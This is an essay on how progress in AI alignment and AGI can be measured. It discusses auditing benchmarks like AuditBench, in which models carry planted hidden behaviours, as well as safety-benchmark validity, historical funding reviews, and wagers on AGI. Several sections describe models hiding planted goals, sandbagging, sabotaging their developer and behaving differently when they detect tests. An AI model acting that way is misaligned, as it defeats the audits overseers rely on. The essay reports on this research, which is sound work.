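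Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, strongly disagreed. He replied that great science produces new concepts that nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. He thought that alignment was a serious problem largely because machine-learning researchers chase scores instead of trying to explain how artificial minds work, and that Marks was asking alignment researchers to do the same.

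Marks answered that people can prove an insight is real by solving a problem that nobody else can. Atomic physicists did this in 1945 by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He added that Ngo's was an argument against setting concrete problems of any kind, not just those with numerical answers.

Ngo replied that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it will solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would explain was about as hard as coming up with the theory. If physicists had tried to maximise a score after Galileo, they would not have known which one to choose. Ngo also thought that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He wrote that junior researchers should be unsure what to work on, because the subject is confusing and their job is to understand misalignment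 better than anyone else does. He saw the problems Marks wanted to fix as signs of a healthy young field.

Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and said he had never called for metrics in general. He had proposed one particular metric after working on auditing for a long time, and Ngo had not explained what was wrong with it. Even if confusion is normal in a field without a paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, an advance that reduces the confusion isn't necessarily bad.

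Marks is right that Ngo's historical examples would count against almost any concrete problem. But the atomic bomb supports a weaker claim than the one he needed. The explosion confirmed what physicists had already worked out, and they hadn't chosen their earlier research for its effect on explosions per gram. Fusion researchers did use a number to guide their work, but they knew from Lawson's theory how it related to a working reactor. No theory relates an auditor's success at finding planted flaws to its chance of finding real flaws in a much more capable system.

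### Roger's and Greenblatt's doubts

Two other researchers raised the kind of specific objection Marks had asked for. Fabien Roger, of Anthropic, thought that most of the difficulty and value lay in building good test models, and that the automated auditor mattered much less. He expected a tool to succeed almost always on some models and almost never on others, so a rise in the average from 50 to 60 percent would be less interesting than a tool that suddenly exposes a flaw no other tool can find. Marks agreed about the test models, but said that automated auditors make the exercise repeatable, whereas human investigators can't repeat it once they know the answer.

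Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worried mainly that the test models would be too unlike the systems he fears. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can often expose them just by talking to the models in many different ways. He did not expect this to work on the most dangerous future systems. He also suspected that some tools would help AI auditors only by making up for their limited abilities, and would be of little use to people. Marks confirmed that good test models were hard to make. The first had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he guessed he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months.

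### Auditing scores since 2025

Researchers soon built much of what Marks had said was missing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open copy of the original test model in December 2025. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then introduced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it, and they used either a stronger or a weaker method to train the models not to confess. The set has one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and training method.

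The auditor is an AI agent that questions a model and makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right, so the score doesn't penalise wrong ones. A company that used the same auditor on a real model might have to investigate nine wrong guesses to find one real flaw.

| Tool | Auditor's success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI writing the openings | 58.0% |
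| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely around the average depending on how the models were trained, much as Roger had predicted. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and may reveal something it would otherwise hide. With this tool, the auditor succeeded 86.6 percent of the time on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, 9 of the 12 tools made the auditor do worse than ordinary chat, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

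The results also give Marks a good reason to test tools by having an auditor use them. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, it didn't use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, which led the auditor to follow false leads. But the auditor was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might not need a second AI to write openings for it. Greenblatt may therefore be right to suspect that some tools mainly compensate for a weak auditor.

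Other groups began to compete on these models. Shenoy and colleagues report a success rate of 59 percent with their adapter, against 53 percent for the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0 percent for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be only one point. Each figure comes from 896 runs (16 for each of the 56 models). Even if the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so it is uncertain which tool is better. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) of Google DeepMind made extra training examples for such adapters by averaging the weights of pairs of models. Their method raised the rate at which AuditBench models named their own hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points.

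The highest detection rate came from exploiting a defect in the test models. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that some AuditBench models leak content from their training documents, which describe a fictional AI called PRISM-4. One group mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2 percent of 18,584 answers. Asked what had inspired a book's author, one model replied that it was PRISM-4's habit of praising people. A commenter from another team reported that an auditor with a tool for finding such leaks detected 73 percent of the hidden behaviours, more than with any other tool evaluated so far. The commenter considered this a problem because a future deceptive AI wouldn't leak like this.

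One of AuditBench's developers replied that some of the damage Arcadia had found in the test models came from training the smaller versions without reasoning, and that the benchmark's main results used different models. Arcadia's leak count also came from the smaller versions. The reply is a fair answer to the claim that the models are badly damaged, but it doesn't make 73 percent a good estimate of how often the leak-finding tool would work on a model without planted documents.

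Two other studies make the scores harder to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) concludes that how easily researchers can interpret a test model depends strongly on how it was trained. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that an automated auditor's results can depend on the background material it gets.

Marks's proposal gave separate groups a common measure, as he had hoped. Ngo's warning also proved correct, since the tool with the best score relied on a quirk of the test, a mild case of Goodhart's law. But the researchers who found the leaks could show how much the leaks mattered only because there was a shared score to raise.

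### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Auditing scores are recent, but developers have long reported results on other safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether those benchmarks measured anything more than general ability. They gave dozens of language models a set of ordinary capability tests and combined each model's results into one score, similar to the general capability indices other researchers use. The score was a weighted sum, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and it captured about three quarters.

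They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as this capability score. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed. If two tests rank five models identically except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9. The table gives approximate values, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

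| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judgements about everyday moral situations | 0.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.8 |
| Brier score | Accuracy and confidence together | Above 0.9 |
| Calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 0.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful acts in text games | −0.5 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.9 |

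A small choice of formula can change how models compare, as with the two measures of confidence. Suppose one model is 60 percent sure of every answer and right 60 percent of the time, while another is 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy, so both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, which gives 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second (lower is better). The second model scores better because it is right more often.

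Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. A developer could train a larger model, watch its score on the ETHICS benchmark rise and announce progress on safety without doing any safety research. They recommended that safety researchers report how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and concentrate on properties that don't automatically improve as models become more capable.

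This is good advice for anyone deciding what to fund, but a highly correlated benchmark may still measure something important. A model that gets fewer facts wrong may be safer for its users. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark valid either, because random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

Later work has supported the main warning. In 2025 Ren and other researchers released MASK, a benchmark that measures what a model believes and then tests whether it will say something else under pressure. More capable models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. This suggests that earlier "truthfulness" scores had risen largely because models knew more.

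Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model. As size increased from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the rate at which models correctly reported a planted habit rose from 37.7 to 77.3 percent. A safety benchmark based on this rate would have tracked capability closely. But without the adapter the rate stayed below 10 percent at every size, so the gain depended on safety research as well as on larger models. Researchers have to run the same models with and without a safety technique to tell whether it contributed to a rising score.

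### Will today's results carry over?

Even a perfect audit of a current model would be only indirect evidence about a superintelligent one. Engineers can learn about a large bridge by testing a small one because they have a theory of how loads change with size. Alignment researchers don't know which of their results depend on current models being easy to supervise, bad at keeping secrets or unable to do much damage.

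Tests can miss rare failures even when nothing changes between testing and use. A model that behaves well in all of 10,000 randomly chosen tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, since a model with that rate would pass every test about 5 percent of the time. At a million uses a day, that would mean about 300 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model will later have more power or face situations that nobody has thought of.

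A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of a certain kind of situation, but never when it detects that it is being tested. If it detects 20 percent of the tests, researchers will see it misbehave in 8 percent of them. If its successor detects 80 percent, they will see misbehaviour in 2 percent. The measured rate has fallen by three quarters, but the successor is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

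Researchers try to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. They can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or ask the model afterwards to classify a transcript as a test or real use. Anthropic points out that the written reasoning may not reflect the model's actual reasoning, and that a model may act on a suspicion that it is being tested without mentioning it. If a model rarely mentions tests, that is therefore weak evidence that it rarely notices them.

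### Theory first

These difficulties are one reason some researchers want to understand the problem before measuring progress on it. In 2018 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described its aim as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A child may reason that if 8 plus infinity equals infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides gives 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too, but later ones developed concepts that let an ordinary student avoid such mistakes. Soares thought people were similarly confused about what it means for a machine to have a goal or to reason about itself.

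On the theory-based account of progress, deconfusion would be a real advance even if no model behaved any better. But outsiders would find it very hard to recognise while it is under way, because someone who is still confused can't easily tell a clarifying idea from an impressive-sounding one. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that its own research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed, and in 2024 it made public communication and policy its priorities. This counts against that programme and against the hope that a small group could deconfuse the subject quickly, but it doesn't show that researchers can do without better concepts.

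In December 2024, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a broader criticism of the field. He argued that most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of those that have to be solved, like a drunk who loses his keys in a dark park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. This can happen without anyone intending it. People who try the hard problems usually have nothing to show for it and leave, while those who choose easier ones publish results, attract money and train newcomers, so over time the field fills up with people who work on easier problems.

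The selection effect is plausible, and a growing number of papers can't refute it, since Wentworth's theory predicts that too. But to claim that researchers are looking in the wrong place, a critic has to know something about where the solution lies, just as someone who claims that a research programme will stop short of its goal has to identify where it will stop. AuditBench offers a partial test. It includes models that are hard to audit, not just easy ones, and reports that no tool helped much with the hard ones, so it at least shows where the tools stop being useful. It remains unclear whether even its hardest models resemble the systems that Wentworth worries about.

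### The empirical optimists

Researchers who lead alignment work at the AI companies tend to be more hopeful. Jan Leike, of Anthropic, wrote in early 2026 that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable, partly because newer models had shown less misaligned behaviour in automated audits. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's alignment methods, wrote in November 2025 that most current models were fairly well aligned. But he still called alignment a hard, unsolved problem, because developers had not yet had to supervise systems much more capable than people, or systems trained to pursue ambitious goals over long periods.

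There is also evidence that audits can catch serious problems in practice. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This would be unlikely to happen by luck, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The result is good evidence that audits can catch clumsy sabotage by current models, but much weaker evidence that they can catch the kind Greenblatt fears.

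Shenoy and colleagues had some success with a harder case, models that deliberately perform below their ability. In an earlier study, ten detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter attached, two such models described this kind of behaviour in 33.0 percent of their answers, compared with 15.8 percent for similar models that didn't deliberately underperform. This is a useful signal, but the adapter didn't reveal exactly what the two models were doing, and the rate of false reports was high.

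Leike and Hubinger know more about their company's models than outsiders do, but they have an interest in its success. Their optimism is easiest to defend if the immediate goal is modest. In a later essay, Carlsmith takes up Leike's idea of a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such an AI would be much closer to current models than a superintelligence would, so results from current models are more likely to apply to it. The plan still depends on people being able to tell whether the AI's research is good.

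### Which alignment work can an outsider check?

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" work, they look at a score, such as how often a model cheats on programming tasks. In what he calls normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can make predictions and run further experiments. He thinks most experimental alignment research is normal science, and that people have judged such work well in physics and biology. In conceptual research, such as describing how a future AI might come to deceive its developers, people can only think about and discuss the arguments. They have been much worse at judging this kind of work, as the long disagreements in philosophy suggest.

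An outside observer will tend to see progress where it is easy to check, whether or not the main difficulty lies there. If auditing scores rise for a year with no agreed conceptual advance, the observer can't tell from the scores whether the concepts are already good enough, nobody made conceptual progress, or someone did and other researchers haven't recognised it.

Carlsmith reports that some people in the field consider conceptual work almost the only kind worth doing, while others consider it irrelevant. He expects building a safe superintelligence to require more conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that building an AI able to do expert alignment research won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Large amounts of automated experimental work could then help people find better ways of judging conceptual work. If building that AI does require such advances,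 experiments could progress for years without bringing the solution much closer.

Conceptual claims sometimes become testable later. Researchers discussed deceptive AI and ways of supervising very capable systems long before they had models to test their ideas on, and they can now test some of those ideas. An observer can compare the results with what different groups wrote beforehand and see whose expectations came true. Like Lakatos's test, this is more useful for judging past work than current work, but it doesn't require the observer to follow every argument.

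Whether alignment research is closer to its goal depends on how the goal is defined. If the goal is for systems to behave as specified, researchers have probably made some progress, because they can now find hidden deviations that they would have missed in 2024, though mostly in test models. The evidence is weaker for Christiano's goal, since it's much harder to establish what a model is trying to do than what it does. Progress toward complete alignment has hardly been measured. In Carlsmith's terms, people are still avoiding the problem. Tests on current models can't show how close anyone is to solving it for a superintelligent agent.

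## How can people who disagree about the goal agree on a verdict?

Governments sometimes have to decide whether to keep funding a field whose researchers disagree about its goal. Official reviews of machine translation in 1966 and of AI in 1973 reached clear verdicts, but the researchers had not agreed to the standards beforehand, and many rejected the conclusions. Scientists, gamblers and companies have since tried agreeing on the test first.

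### The ALPAC report on machine translation

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had funded work on machine translation for about a decade. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired the committee, whose members included linguists, a psychologist and computer scientists.

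ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) allowed two grounds for funding research, either that it was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's work, or that it clearly promised early savings, better performance or a solution to an operational need. Agencies had funded translation research mostly for practical reasons, so the committee mainly asked what the programs could do. It defined machine translation as turning a text into a useful translation without any human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine.

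The committee had evidence on quality, cost and demand. In one study, readers of unedited machine translations of Russian physics scored 29 percent lower on comprehension than readers of human translations, and read more slowly. Even after people edited the machine translations, comprehension was 13 percent lower. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, while a government service that used freelance specialists charged $16 per 1,000 English words. That service had 4,000 translators under contract but needed only about 300 in a typical month.

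ALPAC also printed samples of machine translation. The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow", and two of the four programs translated it as "onion/bow" in a list of plants from a biology experiment. These translations were harder to read than those from a 1954 demonstration, which had used simple or selected sentences. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

ALPAC considered the influence on linguistics by far the most important outcome of the research. When researchers tried to make computers work out the grammar of ordinary sentences, they discovered that many more sentences were ambiguous than linguists had believed. Research that failed on the capability-based account of progress therefore did well on the theory-based account. The committee recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year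 for it.

A letter printed with the report says officials feared that people would overlook this recommendation. According to WordDisk's *ALPAC*, the US government then cut its funding dramatically. Hutchins (1996) notes that most funded research on language processing at the time was on full-scale machine translation, so a cut to translation could easily hurt the rest of the field. Some research did continue, for example at Wayne State University, according to the translation company Pangeanic.

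The committee's short-term forecast held up well. It saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and nine years later Locke (1975), in *Machine Translation*, still wrote that computers could not predict meaning. Its interest in computer aids for human translators was also justified. In a West German experiment, translators took 66 percent longer on average without a computer-made glossary of the text's technical terms, and tools of this kind later became standard.

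The judgement that nobody needed machine translation held up much worse. ALPAC knew of a free translation programme that received five times as many requests as it could satisfy, but dismissed this, arguing that demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable. Decades later, machine translation became nearly free, and people used it for menus, messages and web pages that they would never have paid someone to translate. The committee was probably right about demand at 1966 prices, but it judged the technology's value by that demand, which would grow if the technology succeeded.

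### The Lighthill report on AI

James Lighthill wrote Britain's review alone. McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* recounts that the head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted help deciding on AI grant requests. He asked Lighthill, a famous expert on fluid dynamics who had not worked on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described the survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

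Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted largely of building robots. He judged automation by its practical uses, brain studies by what they contributed to psychology and biology, and the bridge by how much it helped the other two. He thought the bridge had largely failed. His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers 10 options at each step has to examine 10 billion sequences to plan 10 steps ahead, and 10 billion times as many to plan 20. Programs that worked on toy problems therefore often failed on larger ones.

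The council published the survey and four replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). The council then cut its support for AI, and only a few universities kept substantial groups. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the government's Alvey programme for computing research.

Lighthill was right about the combinatorial explosion, which researchers still have to avoid by searching selectively. He also expected automation and brain studies to separate, leaving little in between, which looks wrong now that the most capable AI systems are general-purpose models. McCarthy objected mainly to Lighthill's classification of the field, which had no place for the study of problem-solving in its own right, in machines or animals. He also complained that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. An AI researcher who shared McCarthy's view of the field could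 accept every fact in Lighthill's survey and still reject the verdict.

### A wager on ten tasks

Opponents can avoid much of this argument by agreeing beforehand on what to measure, which result will count, the deadline, and who will decide. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did so on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out their ten tasks at three levels.

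| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

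If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 20/22, or about 91 percent, chance of winning to break even. Both men promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities.

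A panel that Marcus and Brundage both accept will judge the result. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't be enough. They also agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

The threshold makes the hardest tasks decisive. A system that does all six tasks at the first two levels still needs two more. The mathematical task has a fairly exact standard, success on 20 papers out of 20, but a system that passes it must still produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery of the required quality. The wager could therefore depend on whether a few judges think a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

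Early in 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), published on 2 September, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". After GPT-6 Astra was released the next day, he still knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.

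This is one bettor's count, and the panel could disagree. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games is relevant to the video-game task, although "almost any new video game" covers much more than small puzzles on a grid.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a harder case. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude to solve this problem about prime numbers, which had been open since 1859. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus stresses that Alpöge guided the work over several months. The wager requires a discovery "with little or no human involvement", so Marcus has a good case that this one doesn't count. He wrote that condition almost two years before the proof, so he can't have invented it to exclude this result.

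De Toffoli and Duede are in a weaker position in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They propose a new definition under which a proof must be understandable to people and give them insight. The AI proof is 250,000 pages long, so they may well be right that it lacks something mathematicians value. But they proposed the definition after the result, and readers can't tell whether they would have insisted on it if a person had succeeded where AI had failed.

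### Two theories of consciousness

Rival scientists have also tried agreeing on tests, an approach they call adversarial collaboration. The best-known recent example is the Cogitate Consortium's 2025 study in *Nature*, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find it mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays a central part in this. Supporters of both theories designed the experiments with neutral researchers. Before collecting the data, they published their predictions and how they would interpret the possible outcomes.

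The consortium showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. It recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull. The patients with electrodes already had them for medical reasons.

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | At the back; the front adds nothing essential | Also at the front | The front held information about the kind of picture, but little about some other details |
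| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasted; the front generally showed no second burst |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between the front and visual areas |

Each theory made some correct predictions and failed an important one, and neither side conceded. One reason is that the predictions depended on extra assumptions. A supporter of the workspace theory can argue that people barely noticed the pictures disappear, so no second burst was necessary. A supporter of integrated information theory can argue that the electrodes were in the wrong places to pick up the synchrony. By Lakatos's test, such repairs count in a theory's favour only if they lead to successful new predictions. The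 scientists also had not agreed on how many failures, or which ones, would be enough to abandon a theory. The consortium called for a quantitative way of combining such results.

A cruder agreement did lead one side to concede. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. In 2023, at the event where the consortium presented its first results, Koch conceded and gave Chalmers the wine. He could do so without giving up his view of consciousness, because the bet was about what researchers would find by a certain date.

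### How forecasters decide whether AGI has arrived

People who run forecasting platforms face this problem every time they ask about AGI. They need resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. On Metaculus, a well-known question asks when someone will first announce a general AI system. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose it
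- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, if someone gives it a suitable robot body
- score at least 75 percent on every subject of the MMLU knowledge test and 90 percent on average
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

This replaces a vague question with one that people can eventually answer, but it introduces new problems. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it checked. A system that knows virology perfectly might miss the 75 percent mark because the official answers are wrong. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI with easier criteria. Blockchain News reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick thought only one of them was still unmet, playing a classic Atari game. If so, the verdict could depend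 on whether anyone has a model play that game, which would be an odd way to decide whether general AI has arrived.

Criteria can also be met without the event that people had in mind. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) defined a crash by the revenues of three prominent AI companies. One criterion was that Nvidia's data-centre revenue fall below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt gave himself about a one in four chance of winning. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4 percent, and thought that if Remmelt did win, the cause would most likely be something like fraud or internal turmoil at one of the companies. So by Marcus's estimates, if Remmelt had won, there would probably still have been no crash.

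Writers of criteria can reduce disagreement over a verdict by specifying the mistakes they will tolerate. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, asks whether AI will be able to enforce the chess rule that a player who touches a piece must move it. To count, a system must miss fewer than 1 percent of blatant violations and give reasonable explanations in over 90 percent of unclear cases. By contrast, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* let people bet on a "mainstream narrative shift", which requires most people to stop expecting the excitement about AI to fade and start treating it as the next major technology. Honest people reading the same newspapers could disagree about whether this had happened.

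Even good criteria need amendments, because nobody can foresee every case. The Manifold question *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems* relies on a list of problems kept by Epoch AI. In January 2026 the question's creator clarified that problems added to the list later would also count. This was reasonable, but the meaning of the bet now depends partly on what Epoch AI adds.

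### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, a large amount of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a financial reason to dispute that claim.

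In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial definition. OpenAI would have AGI once it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its early investors were entitled to receive. Profits are much easier to check than intelligence, but a company could achieve either without the other. It could earn $100 billion from a very good advertising system that did nothing else, or build a machine with every human ability and earn nothing because it gave the machine away.

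In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Payments to Microsoft and some of its rights to OpenAI's research would depend on the panel's verdict. This took the decision away from OpenAI, but the announcement included no definition for the panel to apply. Experts who disagree about AGI would presumably have kept disagreeing, and the companies would have had a strong reason to care who sat on the panel.

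The companies removed the link in April 2026, so OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 whatever progress its technology makes. When Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" that September, he no longer risked starting a dispute about what OpenAI owed Microsoft. The companies found that they could do business without agreeing on what AGI is.

### What interested parties do to a definition

People with something to gain can choose a definition that they already meet, as Huang did with his billion-dollar standard in March 2026. Research & Development World reports that he had in mind an AI agent whose app would only have to be popular briefly before it "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Someone who read only the headline would not have known how modest this standard for general intelligence was.

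Someone with a stake in the outcome can also choose a narrow definition and turn out to be wrong under it. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this prediction as false. Few people would define AGI as matching his ability to prove theorems, but the definition was clear enough for others to see that he had been wrong.

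Critics also have a stake in the verdict. A well-known sceptic may lose readers by admitting that a machine has passed a test, and can avoid admitting it by reading the criteria strictly. The best protection is for both sides to help write the criteria before either knows which reading will favour it. This is why the terms of the Marcus–Brundage wager are more credible than a list either man might have written alone.

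The choice of judge also matters. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scores ten predictions about AI with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. The predictions are well designed, with an easy one (about an 80 percent chance) and a hard one (about 20 percent) in each of five areas. If those probabilities are right, about four easy predictions and one hard one should come true. But it would be sensible to have people check the scoring, because a model may miss weaknesses it shares with the systems it is judging.

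### How much should a passed test change someone's mind?

Suppose a company announces a new model, and an observer considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the company has made real progress, meaning that the model has also improved at work it wasn't trained for, or it has only trained the model for well-known tests. The model then reaches a milestone everyone expected. The observer thinks the probability of this was 0.9 if the progress is real and 0.6 if the company only trained for the tests.

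Suppose 100 such companies have made real progress and 100 have not. If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second reach the milestone, then 90 of the 150 that reach it have made real progress. Reaching the milestone therefore raises the probability that a company has made real progress from 0.5 to 0.6.

Now suppose the observer gives the model a surprise test instead, which it passes with probability 0.7 if progress is real and 0.1 if not. Then 70 companies with real progress and 10 without it pass, so the probability of real progress rises to 70/80, or 0.875.

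| Test | Passes if progress is real | Passes if only trained for tests | Probability of real progress after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected milestone | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Surprise test | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

The surprise test is stronger evidence even though a company with real progress is less likely to pass it. What matters is the ratio of the two probabilities of passing, called the likelihood ratio, which is 1.5 for the milestone and 7 for the surprise test. To update, the observer multiplies the odds by this ratio:

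odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

About five independent milestones would equal one surprise test, since 1.5 to the fifth power is 7.6. Several similar milestones count for much less, because a company that has trained for one has probably trained for the others.

This method can bring people closer to agreement even if they start far apart. A sceptic who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of real progress should raise that to 44 percent after one successful surprise test and 84 percent after a second, independent one. An optimist who starts at 90 percent should go to 98 percent and then to nearly 100. The gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 15.

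However, they have to agree on the likelihoods. If the sceptic thinks a model trained only for tests would pass half the time, the ratio falls to 1.4, and one success raises the probability only from 10 to about 13 percent. Opponents should therefore discuss these numbers before the test, when neither knows which answer will help them. Past forecasts can show whose numbers to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

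Developers could have seen the Riemann hypothesis coming as a test. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that people had named the problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still didn't expect a solution until 2035. But no developer could have trained a model on the answer, so success would have been very unlikely without a real gain in mathematical ability. The proof is much weaker evidence about legal or medical work, where a model without that gain might do just as well.

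### Which tests to prefer

The most useful test is one that the two sides expect to turn out differently. If Marcus and Brundage both expect a model to pass, neither will learn much from a pass. They should look for a task that Brundage thinks the model will probably manage and Marcus thinks it almost certainly won't. For the same reason, people who expect success and people who expect failure should both help choose the tasks.

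Easy, well-known tests are still worth running because failing one can be informative. In the example above, missing the expected milestone lowers the probability of real progress from 0.5 to 0.2, slightly further than failing the surprise test does. An observer can use familiar tests to detect a lack of progress and new, private ones to confirm progress.

The tests should differ enough that training for one doesn't help much with the rest. People who define the goal differently will also need different tests. Someone who cares about paid work might hold back a set of freelance projects, while someone who cares about learning might commission a new game. If they agree beforehand to run both tests, each can accept the results without accepting the other's definition.

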